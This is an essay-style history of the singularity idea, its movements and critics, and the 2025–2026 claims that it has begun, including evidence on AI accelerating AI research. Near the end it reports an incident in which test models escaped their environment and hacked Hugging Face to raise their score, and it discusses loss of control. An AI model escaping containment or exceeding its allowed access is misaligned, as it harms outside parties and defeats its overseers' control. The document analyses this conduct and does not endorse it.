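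Effective altruism began separately, among Oxford philosophers who wanted donors to do the most good with their money. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated in 2021 that the movement had about 7,400 active members. The two movements soon shared many people and some funders. According to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, Peter Thiel was an early funder of MIRI and spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013.

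Effective altruists disagree about how far to follow their own arguments. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan describes people who accept the case for worrying about AI but reject transhumanism, and others who work on preventing engineered pandemics while donating a fifth of their salaries for malaria nets. Effective altruists call refusing to follow an argument further "getting off the crazy train", and nobody seems to have a principled rule for deciding when to do so.

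Many people in both movements would welcome a safe superintelligence, and some work at AI companies in the hope of making one. Others increasingly doubt that anyone should try. In November 2026 the rationalist Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*, an issue of his newsletter thezvi, on a dispute about "Handoverism", the prospect that people who build superintelligence will end up handing power to it. He raised the possibility that people should not build such machines if the only ways of avoiding this are even worse. A few weeks earlier, in *AI #189*, he had written that opponents of AI safety groups were attacking effective altruism more than any other target. He is a partisan in this fight, but his account suggests how far the argument had moved from the Singularitarians, whom hardly anyone now attacked by name.

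### Kurzweil's optimists

Kurzweil joined Google as a director of engineering at the end of 2012. Singularity University kept "Singularity" in its name and continued to sell courses and conferences to executives. *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported in 2018 that Google was ending its annual grant of about $1.5 million to the university, and that former staff and students had made serious complaints about its management.

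Ben Goertzel, who had praised *Creating Friendly AI* and later directed research at the Singularity Institute, also remained an optimist. In a 2010 essay, he said he could find no rigorous argument for what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that an advanced AI without a proven friendly design would almost certainly destroy humanity. In 2017, during a boom in digital tokens, his project SingularityNET sold about $36 million of them in roughly a minute. The project aimed to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle about the same range of intellectual tasks as a person, under no single company's control.

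### Wood's Singularitarian Stance

David Wood has the word "singularitarian" on his business card. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* he explains what he means by it, in six claims:

1. AGI is possible.
2. It could arrive within a few decades.
3. It would fundamentally change human existence.
4. Once it starts to emerge, people will find it very hard to control.
5. Some of the possible outcomes would do people great harm.
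6. Others would be profoundly good.

Wood supports the first claim by arguing that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so engineers can eventually reproduce what it does. He compares people who cannot imagine a machine with some human ability to an audience that cannot see how a magician does a trick. The audience is sincerely baffled, but that is not evidence of magic. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks such a machine is impossible because they cannot imagine it, but it does not show how long the work will take.

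On timing, Wood cites the physicist Lord Kelvin, who told a reporter in 1902 that no aeroplane would ever be a practical success. The Wright brothers gave large public demonstrations in 1908. Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel less than a year later, and John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed the Atlantic within another ten. The story shows that a field can leap forward after a breakthrough, but not how often this happens. A sceptic could point to nuclear fusion, which has had confident supporters since the 1950s and still supplies no commercial power. Wood himself thinks nobody can name either the earliest possible date for AGI or a date by which it must arrive.

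The third claim depends partly on the race to build AGI having a single winner. Wood thinks the first company to build AGI might become the richest and most powerful on Earth, and that the first military power to use it might force the others to surrender. Either outcome requires a large lead, and in 2026 the leading AI companies were still fairly close.

Wood also rejects Yudkowsky's early belief that intelligence would make a machine ethical. He points out that clever people are not reliably good, and that a machine's idea of ethics might not match ours. Even if a perfect AGI would protect people, the one engineers build may be faulty, or its makers may have removed its ability to refuse a harmful order.

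His argument is weaker where he says that an AGI might depart from its programming as humans have departed from the goals that evolution gave them. Evolution gave people desires, such as those for sex and sweet food, rather than the goal of leaving as many descendants as possible. Those desires used to have that result, and people still follow them. The comparison is therefore a good reason to fear that training will produce the wrong goals, but gives little reason to fear that a machine will abandon the right ones.

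Accepting the six claims does not commit anyone to act, so the stance is closer to Mark Plus's original meaning than to Yudkowsky's, although Wood himself thinks people must act before AGI exists. He writes that only a small minority hold this stance, and blames hype, distortion and bad arguments by critics. Probably only a small minority use the name, but by 2026 many people in AI research and policy would have accepted all six claims without thinking of themselves as Singularitarians.

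### Accelerationists and the forums

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022, partly as a mocking answer to effective altruism. One of its founders was the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* identified him in December 2023. In their early notes, the founders argued that physics favours systems that capture and use ever more energy, that intelligence and markets are such systems, and that people should help them grow. They said they had no special loyalty to biological life. Even if they were right about the physics, they would still need to explain why people should want what it tends to produce.

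The investor Marc Andreessen gave the movement a more practical argument in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, which cites Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. He called slowing AI down a form of murder, because people would die whom AI could have saved. At the rate Yudkowsky used in 2000, about 55 million people die each year, or about 0.7% of everyone alive. Even if AI would end all death the moment it arrived, delaying it by a year would save more lives than it lost if the delay lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. The argument for speed therefore depends on the risk being very small or on delay barely reducing it.

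Thiel, who helped fund Yudkowsky's institute, has moved towards the accelerationists. *EA as Antichrist* tries to explain why he now applies the word "Antichrist" to effective altruists, and insists that he means it literally. On this account, the Antichrist will promise peace and safety but create a stagnant world state, and AI is the only promising technology for escaping stagnation.

Neither side has a membership list, so the best figures for popular interest come from online forums. The Reddit forum r/singularity had more than three million members by 2025, but joining takes one click, and much of the discussion is ordinary AI news. People who found r/singularity too gloomy moved to r/accelerate, which excludes those who want to slow AI down. In 2025 the news site *404 Media* reported that the smaller forum's moderators had also been banning users who thought, after long conversations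 with chatbots, that they had created a god or become one.

### From the Summits to the AI companies

The Singularity Summits had more influence through their parties than through their audiences. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke at the Summit in San Francisco. They were starting DeepMind, a company that aimed to build AGI, and needed an investor who would take the idea seriously. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, according to a 2025 *Wired* article that Keach Hagey drew from her biography of the OpenAI chief Sam Altman. Cade Metz tells the same story in his book *Genius Makers* and adds that Hassabis, once a chess prodigy, began by talking to Thiel about chess. Thiel's fund invested about $2.25 million in DeepMind.

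Legg was already part of the circle. He had worked for Goertzel in the early 2000s and suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to him as a book title.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, founded OpenAI with Altman and others in 2015, partly because they did not want Google to control such a powerful technology. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Some former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its first funding round. He had become a donor to Yudkowsky's institute after reading Yudkowsky's essays.

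The people who worried most about superintelligence helped to launch the companies now racing towards it, but it is harder to say how much difference they made. They supplied early money, introductions and the belief that AGI was reasonable to attempt. Most of the methods came from university researchers on neural networks, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who owed little to the Summits. Hassabis and Legg might have found another investor without Thiel, or started more slowly.

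### What scholars found

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He also visited the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon University and studied users of the virtual world Second Life. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he reported the same beliefs in the old and new texts: the present world is badly flawed, a perfect one is coming, and people will need new bodies to live in it. In the modern version, evolution, rather than God, guarantees that this will happen.

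The anthropologist Abou Farman did fieldwork among people who hoped to escape death, including cryonicists and followers of the singularity. He argued in *On Not Dying* (2020) that their hopes are more than old religious hopes in secular form. Secular medicine and law treat death as the failure of a body, with nothing beyond it. Someone who accepts this may reasonably start to see death as a technical problem.

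Beth Singler, also an anthropologist, mostly studied what people say online. One of her cases was "Roko's basilisk", a 2010 LessWrong post in which a user suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known about it but not helped to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject. Singler compared the idea with Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the stakes are infinite. She found that people who reject religion still often use religious stories and phrases when they talk about AI.

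In a 2021 article, the political theorist Apolline Taillandier read transhumanist writing from the Extropians onwards as political thought. The article takes its title from Yudkowsky's first essay on the subject, "Staring into the Singularity". She found several stories of the future, some of continuing progress and some of a complete break, linked to different politics.

These studies are good evidence about particular authors and groups, but none was designed to measure how common the beliefs are. A resemblance between two sets of texts also doesn't show that readers use them in the same way.

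### The charge that it is a religion

In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), a character calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Some Christians believe that in the Rapture, God will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The science writer John Horgan repeated the joke in *IEEE Spectrum*'s 2008 special issue and seriously argued that the singularity was a religious vision rather than a scientific one. He thought scientists should work on the world's problems instead of dreaming of escape. The philosopher John Gray, in *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), placed Kurzweil in the same tradition as Victorian spiritualists and the Bolsheviks who preserved Lenin's body, all of whom looked to science for a way to defeat death.

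The charge is still common. In September 2026, *Humanity’s Flight 93 Moment* blamed the AI race partly on "anti-human cult-like forces".

Kurzweil replied in *The Singularity Is Near* that being a Singularitarian is a matter of understanding rather than faith, and that he had not been looking for a substitute religion. Yudkowsky has argued that any group with a cause, good or bad, tends to become cultish unless its members resist this. When Horgan put the charge to him in a 2016 interview, he answered that one cannot forecast facts by psychoanalysing the people who believe in them.

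Yudkowsky's point is correct, because a machine's abilities do not depend on why anyone hoped for it. But a forecast of something people badly want, such as an end to death, deserves extra checking, and so does a forecast in which only its believers can save the world.

Some of the charge is easy to confirm from the texts. *The Singularity Is Near* includes a conversation with Bill Gates about what a new religion would need, in which Kurzweil says that a universe that wakes up is about as close to God as he can imagine. Yudkowsky called one of his principles Apotheosis, which means becoming a god. Religious language also reached Silicon Valley. Thiel told Hagey that people should treat Altman "as more of a messiah figure", according to the Kirkus review of *The Optimist*.

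The comparison with the Rapture fits less well. The Rapture divides believers from unbelievers, but the Principles of 2000 excluded anyone who wanted a singularity only for themselves, and Yudkowsky now forecasts that everyone will die, whether or not they believed him. He also publicly gave up his doctrine's central belief within a few years rather than protecting it from criticism. Kurzweil's record is less clear. He has kept his predicted dates while changing much of his explanation for them, although his test for 2029 is specific enough that a machine could fail it.

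### TESCREAL

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmism is close to Extropianism, and longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Gebru and Torres argue for treating the seven as a bundle because their histories and memberships overlap so much. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres claims that little of what is happening in AI makes sense without this bundle.

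Their full paper appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the central claim is that the thinking behind the pursuit of AGI is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru and Torres say that racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread in the movement, and that its members talk about safety and benefiting humanity to evade accountability. Globaia, which published a digest of the paper, cautions that not everyone linked to these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people working on AI are unaware of any connection.

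The shared history is real, since the institute and LessWrong both grew out of the Extropians' circle. The evidence on eugenics is more mixed. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. In 1996 Bostrom sent the Extropians' list a message with a racist claim about intelligence, for which he apologised in 2023. But these facts are weak evidence about the motives of an engineer at an AI company today. The hope of profit and the fear of falling behind would explain much of the spending on AGI even if no investor had heard of transhumanism.

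Writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan accepts that the term can help outsiders. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything in AI policy, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them with Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat people who share the premises of a debate as members of one movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the same complaint when he said he had never met a cosmist.

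Torres replies that accelerationists and effective altruists have nearly identical visions of the future. For some of them, that is true of the distant future, and MIRI's hope for a safe superintelligence has a lot in common with Andreessen's. But they want opposite things from governments now, and a theory that puts them in the same bundle can't predict which policy either will support. Torres also favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so is closer on that question to Yudkowsky than to many people outside the bundle.

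The sharpest disagreement is about longtermism. Torres fears that people who put trillions of future people first will sacrifice those alive today, and some longtermists have published calculations that seem to justify this. Brennan replies that philosophers in these movements usually treat such results as paradoxes to solve, and that people who worry about AI mostly expect AGI within this century. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone in thirty years has enough reason to worry even without considering future generations. Brennan thinks the disagreement is mainly about facts, which seems right for people who expect AGI soon.

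Adam Becker, a journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, criticizes many of the same people in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He thinks their visions appeal to rich technologists because they reduce every problem to one that technology can solve, justify endless growth and promise escape from all limits, including death. Like Horgan, he considers these visions a distraction from present problems.

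Becker's claims about motives are hard to test, but his physical objections are not. One example is his objection to endless growth. If humanity's energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would increase tenfold each century and equal the Sun's entire output in roughly 1,300 years. This rules out endless growth, but it is much weaker evidence against a singularity this century, which would require machines more capable than people but far less energy than a star produces.

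## The claim that the singularity has begun, 2025 and 2026

For most of the idea's history, people expected the technological singularity to come in the future. In 2025 and 2026, the heads of several technology companies said that it had already begun. They used the word in different senses, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who made the best-known of these claims, used it in three senses in one short essay.

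### Altman's gentle singularity

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He thought humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, and that so far this had been much less weird than it ought to be.

"Event horizon" is Vinge's metaphor for the point where prediction fails, but Altman went on to predict the next decade in some detail. He thought 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out new insights, and 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the real world. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, though people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

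Altman also called progress "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Kurzweil describes progress the same way, and a smooth curve has no point that would count as a horizon.

Altman was most careful where he came closest to I. J. Good's argument. Researchers were already using AI to help build better AI, and he called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but added that it was not the same as an AI system updating its own code with no human involved. He also mentioned slower loops, in which income from AI pays for more data centres and robots eventually build more robots.

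The essay combines three ideas that Yudkowsky had tried to separate in 2007. Its claim that AI has begun a "larval" form of self-improvement is modest and probably true, but it doesn't support the much larger claim that we are past the event horizon. Fortune (2025) reported a heated debate on social media and suggested that new research might prove the essay right.

### From Musk's posts to Clark's lecture

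On 4 January 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that "we have entered the Singularity". He was replying to David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, who had said he had done more personal coding over Christmas than in the previous ten years. Holz's remark is evidence that AI saves programmers a lot of time. Musk posted much the same claim on 22 July, and he didn't define "Singularity" in either post.

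Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and saw the singularity as still to come. Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that on 20 May Hassabis said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity" and described the latest AI agents as a dress rehearsal.

Altman returned to the subject in an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He said he had been waiting for it all his life, and that he and others used to talk about it at lunch "in a very not-serious way". ABC took him to mean that AI could now improve itself, perhaps in ways that people would struggle to control. The remark sounded more alarming than he probably intended, because days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked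 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The brothers Patrick and John Collison, who run the payments company Stripe, gave the singularity a starting date. Patrick Collison first said there was "at least a reasonable chance" that people would look back on the first quarter of 2026 as the first quarter of the singularity. In CEOInterviews' transcript *Patrick Collison on AI singularity*, he explained that more businesses had joined Stripe in 2025 and that on average each was doing better. That spring, a speaker in Stripe's *Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross in conversation with John and Patrick Collison* recalled opening the previous day's event by calling it "day 119 of the singularity", which is 29 April if counted from New Year's Day.

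By 19 August, Stripe (2026) had told investors in a letter that it had decided the singularity began on 1 January. The company admitted that the word was "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked", TechSpot reports. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Stripe meant a major inflection point in long-term trends. Its revenue had risen by 41% in a year, and it announced its largest acquisition in the same letter.

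At that rate Stripe's revenue would double in about two years, but a company can grow by winning business from competitors as well as by serving a faster-growing economy. Stripe also said it was imagining a "quadrillion-dollar world". World output is now about $120 trillion a year, so reaching that would take about 70 years at the recent 3% growth rate. Gizmodo objected to treating the money Stripe processes as a measure of technological progress. The Collisons' singularity is an economic boom that doesn't require greater-than-human intelligence.

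Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a more developed case in an October lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok. "The singularity is here," he said, according to Asianet Newsable, and he thought 2026 had brought convincing evidence that it had begun. He had in mind a feedback loop in which better AI helps scientists make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and people use these to build better AI. This is close to Good's idea, but the loop depends on laboratories and power stations as well as software, so it would probably run more slowly. Clark expected science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years", which suggests that he thought most of the acceleration was still ahead.

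He also described a scenario that Anthropic's economists called extreme and "singularity-esque", in which the US economy grows from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is a little over 9% a year for four years, and real growth would be lower if the figure includes inflation. Such growth would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is less than half the 20% a year that Nordhaus used to define an economic singularity.

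Musk made a stronger claim in November. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Two days later Musk wrote that undeniable superintelligence had arrived and welcomed people to the singularity, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. The same day, Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported soon afterwards that nobody had yet verified the proof.

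Even a correct proof would not show that an AI is superintelligent, because that requires surpassing people in practically every intellectual task. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied to Musk that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Driving is only partly an intellectual task, but learning something new from so little practice surely counts as intelligence.

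### The doubters

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the chief executives had defined the word. He therefore tried several definitions himself and rejected the claim under each:

- The age of abundance that Musk and Peter Diamandis had promised has not arrived.
- Technology has not grown beyond human control, because people can still switch it off.
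- Humans have not merged with AI through brain implants, as Kurzweil expects.
- The future has not become impossible to see into.
- No machine far surpasses every human at everything, as Good's would.

On the last point, Marcus cited ten tasks from a bet he had made 18 months earlier with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. By his count, AI could do at most two of them. Someone with no stake in the bet should check his count, but even an AI that could do five or six of the tasks would fall well short of Good's machine.

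Marcus also cited firms that boasted of replacing workers with AI and later quietly hired people again. The rehiring is good evidence against abundance but weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, which could start inside a few AI laboratories while ordinary employers noticed little. Marcus doubts that there will ever be a single moment that people call the singularity, and is confident that there won't be one this decade.

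The computer scientist Stuart Russell cited Altman's statement in June 2026 that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Russell concluded that Altman didn't really believe the threshold had been crossed, and Russell didn't believe it either. His argument is persuasive if the singularity requires AI to do the research that produces its successors. Altman could reply that he only meant the process had begun, but then he would have to explain why it began in 2025 or 2026 rather than when engineers first used computers to design computers. Roman Yampolskiy, who has long warned about superintelligence, said more bluntly that rapid progress "is not itself the singularity."

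Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips run most advanced AI, said in March that people had in effect already achieved AGI. He later dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious machines as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. These views are compatible because AGI is a level of ability, and a machine could reach it without then improving itself very fast.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney rejected the comparison between human and machine intelligence. They argued that there is "no single ladder" for both to climb, since AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. In their view, people imagine a mind catching up with ours because the systems talk like us. This is a good objection to the claim that AI is now smarter than humans overall. It is weaker against the argument for an intelligence explosion,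 which requires machines to be very good at AI research but not at everything a child can do.

Nick Bostrom took the event horizon metaphor more seriously than Altman had. He thought people might enter the singularity without noticing, as a traveller falling into a black hole notices nothing when she crosses the horizon. If he is right, neither Altman, who said humanity was past the horizon, nor Marcus, who said it wasn't, could have known. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He compared current AI to a brilliant, highly educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", because it doesn't keep learning from its work.

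### How much AI speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement is the easiest part of the claim to test, and Anthropic has published the most about it. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defined it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. "We are not there yet," the company wrote, and added that this was not inevitable.

Anthropic reported that AI was already doing much of the work of AI development. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its products, and its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. In one test, Claude Mythos Preview sped up software that trains AI models by an average of 52-fold, compared with about fourfold for a skilled person. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and closed 97% of the gap between the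 starting performance and the best available, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week.

People had chosen the problem in that experiment and written the scoring rules. The systems seem to be strongest on tasks with a clear score that they can repeatedly try to raise. Anthropic said that Claude still had large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue, and choosing a good question is a large part of research.

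In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude directs the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. That is very fast, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The index also measures who does the research, not how fast it goes. If people had to spend as long checking Claude's work as they used to spend doing it, the share would rise without the research speeding up. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

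METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with access to internal data, unreleased models and staff. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main measurement as 1.9 times, based on combined benchmark scores. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty.

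The estimate was higher than many people had expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz compares it with a forecast by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and with Anthropic's earlier figures from its technical reports on new models.

| Source | Speed-up | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 1.15 to 1.3 times | Forecast for 2026 |
| Anthropic, report on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times | Estimate in September |
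| Anthropic, report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | Progress without the newest internal models |
| METR | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Progress since October 2025, including unreleased models |
| Anthropic staff | About 12 times | Their own guesses at their productivity with the best internal model |

METR considered the staff's guesses very weak evidence because people had made them quickly in informal polls. Even if the guesses were accurate, a twelvefold gain for individuals might not make the company 12 times as fast. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of the steps in a project and no faster at the rest, the whole project would go only about twice as fast, because the unimproved steps would take up most of the remaining time.

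A doubling of pace could be the start of an intelligence explosion or the effect of one very useful tool. A tool that doubled the pace once would bring two years of progress, at the old rate, every year. In an explosion the multiple would keep rising, perhaps to four and then to eight. METR's comparison covers only about a year since the acceleration began, which is too short to tell which is happening. METR did find that AI's contribution was growing, which is some evidence for a rising multiple. The increase from 1.5 to 1.9 in the table is weaker evidence because the estimates use different data.

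The arithmetic is also consistent with Anthropic's earlier finding. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. That is a little short of a doubling, though a doubling is within the range of uncertainty. According to Infobae, METR also cautioned that the scores come from tasks that are easy to check, so they might exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no major obstacle in computing power, data or methods that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

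Readers mostly have to take METR's word for these conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the removal means outsiders cannot check the most important measurement so far of whether AI is speeding up its own development. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI could not yet, by itself, make the most important contributions to training a model.

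The public evidence looks less dramatic. In September 2026 Ramez Naam, who had earlier argued that designing better minds might get harder too quickly for an intelligence explosion to occur, asked where the explosion was. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's released models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise a steady rate of progress, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that reading out. He may well be right about Anthropic's test scores, but results on real research would be better evidence of a self-improving process than scores on short, checkable tasks.

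Release dates are a poor guide to whether the singularity has begun, because a trend in them can easily mislead. Anthropic's successive top models came 444, 186 and 73 days apart, according to *Forbes* figures cited by Shivam. Each gap was about 40% of the previous one. If that had continued, Anthropic would have released infinitely many models within about the next 50 days. Instead, the gap settled at roughly 60 days. Version numbers are also partly a marketing decision.

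Other companies have described the same process in looser terms. *2027*, a personal newsletter by therandomarchivist, reports that the Google co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. It also reports that OpenAI rated a model it released in November as "High" for self-improvement. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, "High" meant roughly that the model was as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Fully automated AI research belonged to the next level, "Critical".

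Anthropic's share prospectus adds a commercial reason for keeping the loop going. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company plans to "close the loop", so that AI builds better AI, and warns investors that it could lose to its rivals if it fails. In an updated version of the prospectus, Anthropic said that it might soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated progress driven by AI, but that it had not found that any current model had passed it. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company also admitted it had sometimes been slow to notice such acceleration.

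Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks, based on METR's report and Anthropic's own safety policy, that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The disagreement is partly about how to interpret an uncertain number close to two. Anthropic has mixed incentives, because rapid self-improvement may attract investors, but crossing its own threshold would pressure it to do more about safety.

All sides agree that recursive self-improvement in the strict sense has not arrived, because people still direct the research and make its most important decisions. AI clearly does some of the work that makes its successors more capable, which meets a broader definition of the term, but this is well short of an intelligence explosion or a technological singularity.

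### What losing prediction or control would look like

Anyone claiming that the future has become unpredictable would need a record of informed forecasts that had begun to fail because greater-than-human minds were shaping events. Comparing forecasts in areas that AI had transformed with forecasts in areas it had barely touched would help to distinguish that cause from ordinary bad luck.

The few forecasts discussed here suggest the opposite or prove little. Altman predicted in 2025 that AI would produce new insights the following year. In July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. His forecast was fairly accurate on this point, although he had placed himself past the event horizon. Greenblatt's forecast was too low, but an error between 1.3 and 1.9 is common enough in forecasting.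 Marcus points out that Musk had promised AGI by 2025. That forecast failed because AI advanced less than Musk had predicted.

The evidence about control is more worrying. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, and had deliberately reduced their safeguards. The models found an unknown flaw, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get material that would help them with the test. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions by the models over several days, and found that they had changed tactics whenever something blocked them.

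James Barrat, who has written books warning about AI, took this as proof that AI had "slipped from our control". He was the only one of the five experts in Shivam's account who agreed with Altman. Marcus replied that a human had launched the exercise and that ordinary safeguards or a physical firewall would have prevented it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge pointed out that the models always pursued the goal of getting a high score, but in a way nobody wanted.

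The incident still counts as a temporary loss of control because OpenAI didn't prevent the attack, though Marcus is right that it could have. The fact that the models kept to their goal isn't very reassuring, because a system can do serious harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it, as Yudkowsky has argued since 2001. This is true even if Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, is right that AI systems "do not want anything" and that their purposes come from people.

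A lasting loss of control would be easier to recognise. Operators would try to stop a system and fail, or would find that it had secured its own money and computing power and could keep running without them. No such case was publicly known by December 2026. Marcus's off switch exists, but control can also fail if no company or government dares to use it first. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described something like this when he joined more than 1,100 colleagues across the industry in asking governments to prepare ways of slowing development.

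### What AI researchers think of the argument

The public claims come from a few prominent people, several of whom sell AI. Surveys give a better idea of ordinary opinion in the field, although the large ones predate the claims.

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and reported the results in 2017. They asked some of the researchers to judge a version of Good's argument, that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of those who answered, 12% thought the argument quite likely to be broadly correct, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely.

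Grace and a larger team repeated the question in late 2023 in a survey of 2,778 researchers. Slightly more than half of those who answered it gave the argument at least about an even chance of being correct. ChatGPT, released between the two surveys, had changed many researchers' views about when powerful AI would arrive, but it seems to have had little effect on whether they expected an intelligence explosion afterwards.

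Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers broadly agreed that AI would move from assisting developers to working as a developer, but disagreed about what would follow. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers see unreleased systems that academics don't, but they also work among people who expect those systems to change the world. The interviews can't show how common either view is.

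None of these researchers addressed the question that Altman, Musk and Clark raised. Grace's version of the argument starts when AI already does nearly all research and development. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development in August 2026.

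## How to prepare the public: the argument from 2009 to 2026

Singularitarians have always thought that people should act before the singularity, but they have disagreed about who should take part. In 2000 Yudkowsky hoped that politicians and television would be focused on other things. By 2026 his institute, the heads of several AI companies and tens of thousands of signatories to open letters were appealing to the public. They wanted more *public preparedness*, the extent to which citizens, institutions and governments understand a possible singularity and have planned for it.

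### The case in four steps

The argument for preparing early usually goes like this:

1. The singularity may come soon, perhaps within a decade or two.
2. Once it begins, it may move too fast for people to learn from their mistakes.
3. People can influence it most before it begins.
4. Most people and governments are not ready.

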